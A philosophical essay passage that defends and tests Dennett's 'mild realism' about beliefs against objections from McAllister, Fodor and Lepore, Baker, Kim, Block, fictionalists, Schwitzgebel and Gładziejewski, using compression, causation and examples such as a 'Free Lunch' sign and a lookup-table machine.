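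If a different process replaces the random interference, changing nearly all the dots where the two patterns disagree and hardly any of the others, the frame will come out black above and white below, with perhaps 5 per cent of the dots wrong. Describing the frame with the bogus pattern now takes only about 258 bits plus the pattern's rule, while using bar code saves nothing because it is wrong about half the time. But the printer is still producing bar code. McAllister concludes that we can't tell which pattern has a cause in the world from how briefly each one describes the data.

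He also has a positive argument, which is that the world produces the whole of any dataset, so it must produce every part, including every pattern. For example, some of the influences on the sea must be responsible for any arbitrary pattern in its heights, because otherwise that component, and so the total height, would be undetermined. Even what scientists call noise has causes. Astronomers studying starlight used to disregard the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their records, but Elizabeth Griffin later used them to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

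So if any pattern is real, they all are. McAllister sees this as completing Dennett's idea rather than refuting it. Scientists can still choose which patterns to study, for whatever reasons they like, but they can't claim the others are less real.

### What a remainder costs

If this were right, beliefs would be real patterns, but so would everything in a horoscope, and Dennett would gain nothing by calling beliefs real. He has several possible replies.

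One is that describing data as a pattern plus a remainder does not in itself compress the data. Anyone can describe the five readings as digits of pi plus a remainder, but they then have to send both the mention of pi and the remainder, which is as irregular as the readings were. The same is true of the frames. A pattern of 900 dots picked at random has less than one chance in 10²² of matching frame D at two-thirds of the dots. Even if it did match, it would save only 77 bits on the exceptions, and stating the pattern would take about 900. Every dataset contains every pattern in McAllister's sense, but hardly any of those patterns shorten its description.

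The line between real and spurious patterns falls where a description is no shorter than a full list of the data. That point isn't arbitrary, as a cutoff at 10 per cent noise would be, although the choice of language blurs it a little when there are few data. Prediction has a similar natural boundary. A rule for predicting whether dots are black or white still beats tossing a coin if it is wrong 35 per cent of the time, but not if it is wrong half the time.

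McAllister says that real data typically have high complexity, but a defender of compression needs data that can be compressed. Real data often can be. Suñé and Martínez note that McAllister's earlier claim that empirical data are incompressible is hard to reconcile with everyday file formats, which shorten photographs and sound recordings without losing any data.

He is right that the order in which we make observations can't affect what exists. But economy and prediction are more closely related than he suggests by treating them separately. *Compression presupposes its object*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, cites a 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues. They proved that a procedure which compresses a sample of labelled examples also has some guarantee of getting new examples right. The theorem assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so it gives no reason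 to believe that the future will resemble the past. But under that assumption, it explains why a short rule that fits a lot of data is more than a convenient summary.

The case of the changed noise is less damaging than it looks. To make the bogus pattern win, the new process had to change almost exactly the dots where the two patterns differ, so black above and white below was built into the process. The pattern was no longer bogus, because the process had put it there. Dennett never said that we can tell from data how they were produced. He denied that frame F contains bar code, even though a program for printing bar code had produced it, and he could say the same about the printer. A photograph taken in thick fog may contain no trace of a lighthouse, but that doesn't show that the lighthouse has gone or that photographs are no guide to lighthouses.

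McAllister's positive argument is the weakest part of his case. A dataset can have causes even if some of the parts we could divide it into do not. A shopper's bill of £7 is the sum of £100 and minus £93, but she didn't buy anything for £100. In the same way, we can write the height of the sea as a portrait of Napoleon plus a remainder without supposing that anything pushes the water into that shape. Scientists can also look for a difference in how the parts behave. The tidal part of the data changes when the Moon's position does, while nothing we know of would change the portrait and leave the remainder alone. And the ozone lines were worth going back for because they were orderly. Their discovery shows that noise sometimes contains a further pattern, as Brown found with Jones's dots, but not that every arbitrary component of the noise is one.

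Dennett could also give up the idea that a pattern must be either real or not. Geometry Matters describes a pattern's presence in data as "a matter of degree", and compression gives those degrees a rough meaning. The bar code pattern is strongly present in frame D, faintly present in frame E and absent from frame F. McAllister's conclusion that all patterns have an equal claim depends on counting every pattern as simply present, however much noise must be added to it to match the data.

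To answer McAllister, Dennett needs only the claim that a pattern can be more or less present in some data, which is easier to accept than the claim that a thing can more or less exist. On this view, folk psychology as a whole would be nowhere near the borderline, since we would predict one another far worse without it. A single belief might be much closer. If a man acts almost exactly as he would if he had no opinion about his neighbour's honesty, then saying that he distrusts her does very little to shorten a description of his behaviour.

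## Is mild realism a stable position?

Within two years of publishing *Real Patterns*, Dennett regretted the name "mild realism", calling it "at least a tactical mistake" in *Back from the Drawing Board*. He regretted the label "instrumentalist" even more. The philosopher Ned Block had talked him into accepting it, and people then assumed that any argument against instrumentalism about electrons also refuted him. The metaphysician Jaegwon Kim complained that Dennett gave examples but never the principles behind them. Dennett replied that he would feel obliged to supply principles once the experts on what exists had agreed about smiles, opportunities and voices, and that until then they could add his view to their list of puzzles.

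That is a sensible way to avoid tedious arguments, but it doesn't show that a middle position exists. Even if compression picks out real patterns, a mild realist about beliefs might turn out, when questioned, to be an eliminativist, or a realist of Fodor's kind who hasn't yet investigated what happens inside the head.

### Beliefs and ballast

Fodor and Lepore thought Dennett was already an eliminativist. They used "interpretivism" for the view that having beliefs depends on how others can best interpret you. They argued that an interpretivist holds that "strictly speaking" nobody really has beliefs. They added that nothing helps a creature survive unless the creature really has it, so an interpretivist can't explain beliefs by saying that evolution favoured the animals that had them.

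Dennett replied with a parody in which someone decides that centres of gravity, unlike atoms, are mere posits. This person concludes that, strictly speaking, no sailboat has a centre of gravity, so a centre of gravity can't do much to keep a sailboat from capsizing.

Yet a low centre of gravity does help a boat. Moving 300 kg of ballast two metres down into the keel of a 2,000 kg boat lowers the boat's centre of gravity by 30 centimetres. When the boat leans at 30 degrees, this helps to right it as much as a 75 kg sailor sitting four metres out on the high side. The parody's mistake is to infer that a boat has no centre of gravity because a centre of gravity is not a thing like an atom. Dennett thought Fodor and Lepore had made the same mistake by making him choose between realism and eliminativism before asking whether those were the only options.

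Fodor and Lepore could still distinguish beliefs from centres of gravity. A boat has its centre of gravity whether or not anyone interprets it. But if beliefs can't exist without interpreters, they can't have helped animals escape from predators in the long period before there were any interpreters.

Dennett's criterion for real patterns answers the objection that beliefs depend on an interpreter, because it requires only that a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone gives it. If a hare's movements are easiest to describe by saying that she knows where the fox is and wants to avoid it, the same was true of hares when nobody was around to describe them, and being organised that way kept them alive.

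The objection has some force where interpretations conflict. One naturalist may say that the hare believed there was a fox behind the hedge, and another that she believed only that something dangerous was there. If no fact decides between them, then strictly speaking the hare had neither of these exact beliefs, so neither can have saved her. But both naturalists agree that she knew which way to run, and that knowledge could have saved her.

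### Is design a matter of interpretation too?

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in *Instrumental Intentionality* (1989) that Dennett's position failed because his official theory conflicted with how he used its key concepts. She began from what she called an austere dichotomy, accepted by many physicalists (who hold that everything is physical): either beliefs are scientifically respectable, or everyone who attributes a belief to anyone says something false. Dennett had offered his position as a third option.

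The concept of design shows how such a conflict can arise. On Dennett's official theory, the physical stance describes what is there, while a thing has beliefs only in relation to a strategy for predicting it. The design stance comes between the two, which raises the question of whether it is a plain fact that hearts are for pumping blood or just a useful way to treat them.

If what a thing is designed for is a plain fact, then it may also be a plain fact that part of a frog's brain is for detecting flies, and so that its activity represents a fly. Facts about beliefs would then follow from facts about design, and beliefs would no longer depend on a stance. But if design does depend on a stance, so does much of biology, and the official theory can't contrast beliefs with the solid facts of science.

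Dennett chose the second alternative. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, he said that biologists who attribute a function to something are answering a "why" question with reasons that belong to nobody, which he called "free floating rationales". Fodor and Lepore had mocked his talk of Mother Nature's reasons with a story about Father Erosion and the Tree Fairy. Dennett replied that he was describing what biologists do, and that anyone who rejects such reasons can't say that an eagle's wings are for flying. He also disagreed with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who seemed to expect evolutionary history to settle what each device in the brain is for. Dennett thought functions were as open to rival interpretations as beliefs.

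This choice would be disastrous if whatever depends on interpretation were unreal. But in 1991 Dennett could say that functions and beliefs are both real patterns. Baker's article appeared two years earlier, and she noted that he might no longer hold all the views she attributed to him. On this reply, beliefs are no longer special. If hearts and wings need the same mild realism, we learn less about beliefs from the word "mild" than we seemed to, and Dennett moves closer to Rorty, who treated beliefs and tables alike.

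A second conflict arises because taking the intentional stance itself requires beliefs and desires. A player who treats a chess computer as rational wants to predict it and believes that this will work. If having beliefs consisted in someone's taking the stance towards you, the first interpreter would have to have beliefs without having been interpreted. The criterion helps here again, because a pattern doesn't need an actual interpreter. But we can't say what the pattern is without using words like "believes", and Dennett had no formula for replacing them.

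In *Saving Belief*, Baker (1987) argued that we can't do without concepts such as belief, that we can't reduce them to concepts that don't involve meaning, and that they therefore need no foundation in physicalism. Dennett could accept the first two claims and still ask what belief talk describes. Without some test like compression, it is hard to explain why our need for the concept of belief is evidence that beliefs exist, when an astrologer's need for horoscopes is not evidence that the stars influence us.

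Wilkerson (1997), in *Real Patterns and Real Problems*, aimed at "making Dennett respectable on patterns and beliefs". Any such defence has to explain how beliefs can be both relative to a stance and objective. Speed is similarly both relative and objective. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to a passenger. People have to choose what to measure its speed against, but once they have chosen, their wishes don't affect the answer. In the same way, people may choose to describe a woman in terms of beliefs and desires, but what she does then determines how short and accurate the description can be.

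The comparison removes the appearance of contradiction, but it works less well in the cases that divided Dennett from Davidson, where two interpretations of one person conflict. Physicists can convert a speed measured from the track into one measured from another train, but there is no rule for converting one of these interpretations into the other.

### Can a pattern bring in a crowd?

Calling beliefs real may seem hollow if they don't do anything, and Kim's exclusion argument is a reason to think they don't. Suppose a woman reads a "Free Lunch" sign, believes it and walks into the restaurant.

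1. The movements of her legs have a sufficient physical cause, which runs back through her nerves to her brain.
2. Her belief is not identical to that physical cause. For Dennett it is a pattern, and people with quite different brains can share it.
3. Events don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two marksmen hit the victim at the same instant.

It seems to follow that her belief didn't move her legs.

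*It Is What You Think* quotes a similar worry about meaning from the philosopher Fred Dretske. An event inside a person may have a meaning and may affect things around it, but the fact that it means what it does "won't help explain" those effects. Dretske's best-known illustration is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense.

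Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett was saying that beliefs have no causal powers. In a footnote, Dennett blamed this on a "simplistic notion of causation" and compared the effects of a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign in New York and Tokyo. Suppose that 4% of people who believe the offer go in, and 0.2% of everyone else. If 900 of every 1,000 passers-by in New York understand and believe the sign, about 36 go in. If only 200 do in Tokyo, about 10 go in. Changing the colour of the Tokyo sign would leave the figure at 10, but translating it into Japanese might raise it to 38.

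The sign therefore differs from the soprano's song, which would affect the glass in the same way whatever her words meant. The sign would affect the crowd very differently if it meant something else to people.

Dennett overstated his case by writing that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has "ipso facto discovered a causal power". A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. The test he mentioned next, changing one thing to see whether the other changes, distinguishes the sign from the barometer.

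Later philosophers built a theory of causation on this test. The best-known version is by James Woodward, who had earlier helped defend folk psychology against Churchland. Roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Philosophy Now's *Causes As Local Oomph* describes a related view, on which causes are "handles" that people can use to make things happen, and objects that gravity moved the tides before anyone existed to use a handle. Woodward's version avoids this objection because an intervention need not be something a person could do. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tides would be about an eighth as high, whether or not anyone could move the Moon.

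A defender of Kim can reply that translating the sign in the restaurant experiment changes people's brains as well as their beliefs. To show that the belief itself matters, we would have to change it while keeping the brain the same, which is impossible if beliefs depend on brains.

But this demand would rule out far too many causes. Nobody can raise a bus's centre of gravity without moving some of its matter, yet putting luggage on the roof makes the bus tip over more easily. The height of the centre of gravity explains this better than the exact arrangement of the suitcases, because many other arrangements would have given the same height and the same result. Likewise, the woman would have gone into the restaurant even if a few of her neurons had fired differently, as long as she still believed the offer, but she would probably have walked past if she hadn't believed it.

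Kim could insist that he was asking what produces the movement of her legs, not what makes a difference to it. Perhaps only physical events produce anything in that sense. But then a high centre of gravity doesn't produce accidents either, so beliefs are no worse off than other abstracta. Dennett complained that philosophers had taken their "pinched notions of causality" from a few examples in physics and chemistry. *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* similarly argues that determinism seems to threaten free will only to someone with an idea of causes that science has undermined.

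Gall, who draws on both Dennett and Baker to criticise Fodor, goes further and suggests that everyday psychology has its own kind of causality, distinct from physical causality. Dennett didn't need a separate kind, because the restaurant manager can test the wording of a sign the same way she tests the temperature of the oven.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Dennett's reply to Kim depends on what beliefs do. In 1981 Block had already described a machine that seems to do everything a thinker does, at least in conversation, without thinking. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

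Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. If the person has a million sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns allow 10⁶⁰ conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything that could talk sensibly for an hour would therefore have to work out its answers in some cleverer way, and would deserve to be called a thinker.

This reply answers the question of whether a real conversation is good evidence of thought. But Block was asking what thought is, and an impossible machine can still be a fair test of a definition. Dennett himself drew lessons from a chess player in the Game of Life that nobody had built.

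By the criterion for real patterns, the machine seems to have beliefs. A record of its conversations would be much shorter if it described the machine as someone who thinks that it will rain and hates golf. Dennett could accept this, since he never minded attributing beliefs to chess computers. He might add that the pattern is not very projectible, because the machine has no replies after sixty minutes, but Block could always imagine a longer list.

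Or he could credit the pattern to the programmers, who decided what a sensible person would say at every point. That would be like crediting the Martians with the beliefs of a robot they operate by remote control. This answer fits Block's diagnosis, but it makes the beliefs depend on the behaviour's origin as well as its pattern.

Bennett's stricter test gives some support to Block. It rules out saying that a thermostat closed a switch because it perceived a temperature below 65 degrees, wanted 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett's reason is that one simple mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does. Block's machine also works in the same way every time, by finding its place in the list and printing a line. But knowing this doesn't tell anyone what the next line will be. To predict it, someone without the list would have to ask what a person who hates golf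 would say.

Dennett may do better to require that a believer exploit the patterns in its own behaviour. Block's list, like a bit map, compresses nothing. A human brain has fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, so it can hold a lifetime's worth of sensible replies only by relying on regularities in the world and in conversation. Gładziejewski similarly describes a large language model as a heavily compressed version of the text it learned from. By this standard, a language model differs from Block's list in the right way, though it may lack other things a believer needs.

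Dennett had no principled reason to refuse to look inside a system. In his 1993 replies he ridiculed the idea of a "zagnet", which is physically just like a magnet but isn't one. His slogan was "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything", and he included what happens in the brain. Block's machine is unlike a zagnet because anyone could open it and discover that it differs physically from a person.

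But looking inside a system to decide whether it has beliefs conflicts with Dennett's earlier claim, in *True Believers*, that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. If a system that talks perfectly can fail to be a believer because it has the wrong machinery, then being predictable in this way is not enough. Dennett would have moved slightly towards Fodor, but only slightly, since a brain can exploit regularities without containing a sentence for each belief.

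### Fictions and abstractions

A philosopher who likes Dennett's account of folk psychology but not his claim that beliefs are real can be a fictionalist. Fictionalists hold that talk of beliefs is a useful pretence that we should continue. The main current defence is Adam Toon's book *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon says that the idea of the mind as "an inner world of representations" is merely a useful fiction.

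Toon thinks we based this fiction on real notes, maps and pictures. When we say that a friend believes the train is late, we talk as if this were written on a note in her head, to describe what she is like and what she will probably do. Similarly, people who say that Lecce is on the heel of Italy are pretending that Italy is a boot, but what they tell us about Lecce is true. So if neuroscientists find no notes in the head, that doesn't discredit talk of beliefs.

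Toon acknowledges Dennett as an important influence, and observes in *Minds materials and metaphors* that Dennett rejected the label "fictionalist". Dennett did, however, call the self a fiction. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), he replied to Baker's criticism of this view, saying that she had missed the possibility of a "theorist's fiction", such as the Equator or a centre of gravity, which is an abstraction rather than an illusion. He compared such fictions to dollars, poems and software, which aren't made of any material but depend on material things to carry them.

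Toon and Dennett agree about nearly everything that a scientist could check. Both expect folk psychology to keep working, and neither view requires sentences in the brain. They disagree about whether "she believes that the train is late" is literally true, which depends on what the sentence means. If it means that she has an inner representation, it may well be false, and Toon is right to call it a fiction. But if it means only that she fits a certain pattern, it is true whenever she does, and there is no need to treat it as a fiction.

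*Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) offers some evidence about what people mean by "belief", drawn from psychologists' experiments on how people attribute beliefs and explain behaviour. Many psychologists assume, citing Davidson, that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes. Curry finds no objective grounds for this assumption and argues that recent experiments fit better with Gilbert Ryle's view that people treat beliefs as "patterns of living", which put behaviour in context. If Curry is right, most people are already talking about something like Dennett's patterns. That would favour mild realism over fictionalism and weaken Churchland's claim that folk psychology is a theory of hidden states.

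Fictionalists also face an objection called cognitive collapse. Pretending is something that minds do, so anyone who says that all mental states are fictions seems to need at least one real mental state, the pretence. Toon argues that fictionalists can answer this objection. It is less of a problem for mild realists, who think that people who pretend really do have the beliefs and intentions involved.

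Krzysztof Poslajko's *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) is even closer to Dennett's view, though it appears to contradict it. Poslajko rejects eliminativism and says that beliefs exist but are not real. Dennett used "real" to separate centres of gravity from the lost sock centre, although both exist if any abstract objects do. So he and Poslajko agree that something can exist without being real, but disagree about what else being real requires. Poslajko has the better case if it requires a distinct kind of inner state with causal powers of its own, and Dennett does if it requires having a role in successful predictions. This difference over the meaning of "real" is a poor reason to abandon either position, but it suggests that "mild realism" and "anti-realism" are sometimes names for the same view.

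### Matching a stereotype

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account is a more substantial rival. On this account, to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype of how a person with that belief tends to act, think and feel. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to go there when she wants milk, say there is some if asked, and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. The account requires no inner sentence, and it allows a person to have a belief to a greater or lesser degree.

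Schwitzgebel describes a professor, Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and she expects less of black students before they have said anything. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing that all races are equally intelligent. We can describe exactly which parts of the stereotype for that belief she fits, and there is no further question of what she really believes.

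Dennett could say much the same, since a pattern can fit a person well in some respects and badly in others. But his account would have more trouble separating Juliet's two sets of tendencies, because the intentional stance starts by treating her as a single rational agent. Schwitzgebel's account doesn't start there, so it can simply list what she tends to do.

Schwitzgebel's account also handles Block's machine more easily. Surprise at an empty shelf is partly a feeling, and the machine presumably has no feelings, so it matches only the outward part of the stereotype. But this answer requires a way to tell which things have feelings, and Dennett was trying to do without one.

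On the other hand, a stereotype is only a list of tendencies until someone explains why they belong together. People who say there is milk in the fridge also tend to look there, because looking there makes sense for someone who wants milk and thinks it is there. Dennett's assumption of rationality supplies that explanation, and it lets us predict what someone will do in a situation that no stereotype covers. The two accounts are compatible if stereotypes are compact descriptions of patterns in what people do. A mild realist could then borrow Schwitzgebel's treatment of people like Juliet without giving up Dennett's criterion.

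### Patterns in what we sense

Dennett mostly took for granted that people can find the patterns they use. Gładziejewski tries to explain how, using predictive processing, a theory that Dennett endorsed late in his career. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions are wrong.

Probability theory provides the connection with compression. The efficient code used earlier for the dots can also encode hypotheses, with unlikely ones taking more bits. The hypothesis that the evidence makes most probable is then the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the hypothesis and the data described with its help.

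Suppose a hotel guest sees what looks like a door. She thinks there is a one in 32 chance that it is painted on the wall, so that hypothesis takes 5 bits to encode, against about 0.05 for a real door. Then she reaches for the handle and touches a flat surface. If the chance of that is one in 1,024 with a real door and one in two with a painting, it adds 10 bits to the total for the door and 1 bit to the total for the painting. The totals are then about 10 bits for the door and 6 for the painting, so she should conclude that it is a painting, at odds of about 16 to 1.

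The brain probably can't do this calculation exactly. According to predictive processing, it approximates the answer by reducing variational free energy, which also combines a penalty for fitting the data badly with a penalty for complicated changes of mind. This partly settles how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, which Dennett had left to convenience. The formula sets how much each penalty counts, but evolution and experience shaped the model the brain applies it to.

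Gładziejewski concludes that doors, tigers, selves and beliefs are real patterns in the data of our senses. He calls this a realism, "even if not 'industrial-strength'", but it covers only structure. We can know how the things around us are related, such as that turning this handle lets us into that room, but we can't learn from the patterns alone what fills the door's role in that structure. A brain in a vat fed the same signals by a computer would find the same patterns, and Gładziejewski accepts that the door in its world would be as real as ours.

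This may be tolerable for doors, since we mostly want a door to look, feel and open like one. It is harder to accept for beliefs. Suppose a woman in a vat seems to meet her friend off the 6.15 train every week, and the computer produces the friend's words and movements from something like Block's list. Her sensory data contain all the patterns that normally lead us to attribute beliefs to a friend. On Gładziejewski's account those patterns are real, even though there is no friend to have the beliefs.

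Gładziejewski also differs from Dennett in looking for the patterns in other people's senses rather than in what the believer does. A castaway whom nobody ever sees produces no patterns in anyone else's senses, but there is still a pattern in what she does. If mild realism is to be about her beliefs, and not just about other people's experience of her, mild realists have to keep to the pattern in what she does and give some account of what produces it.
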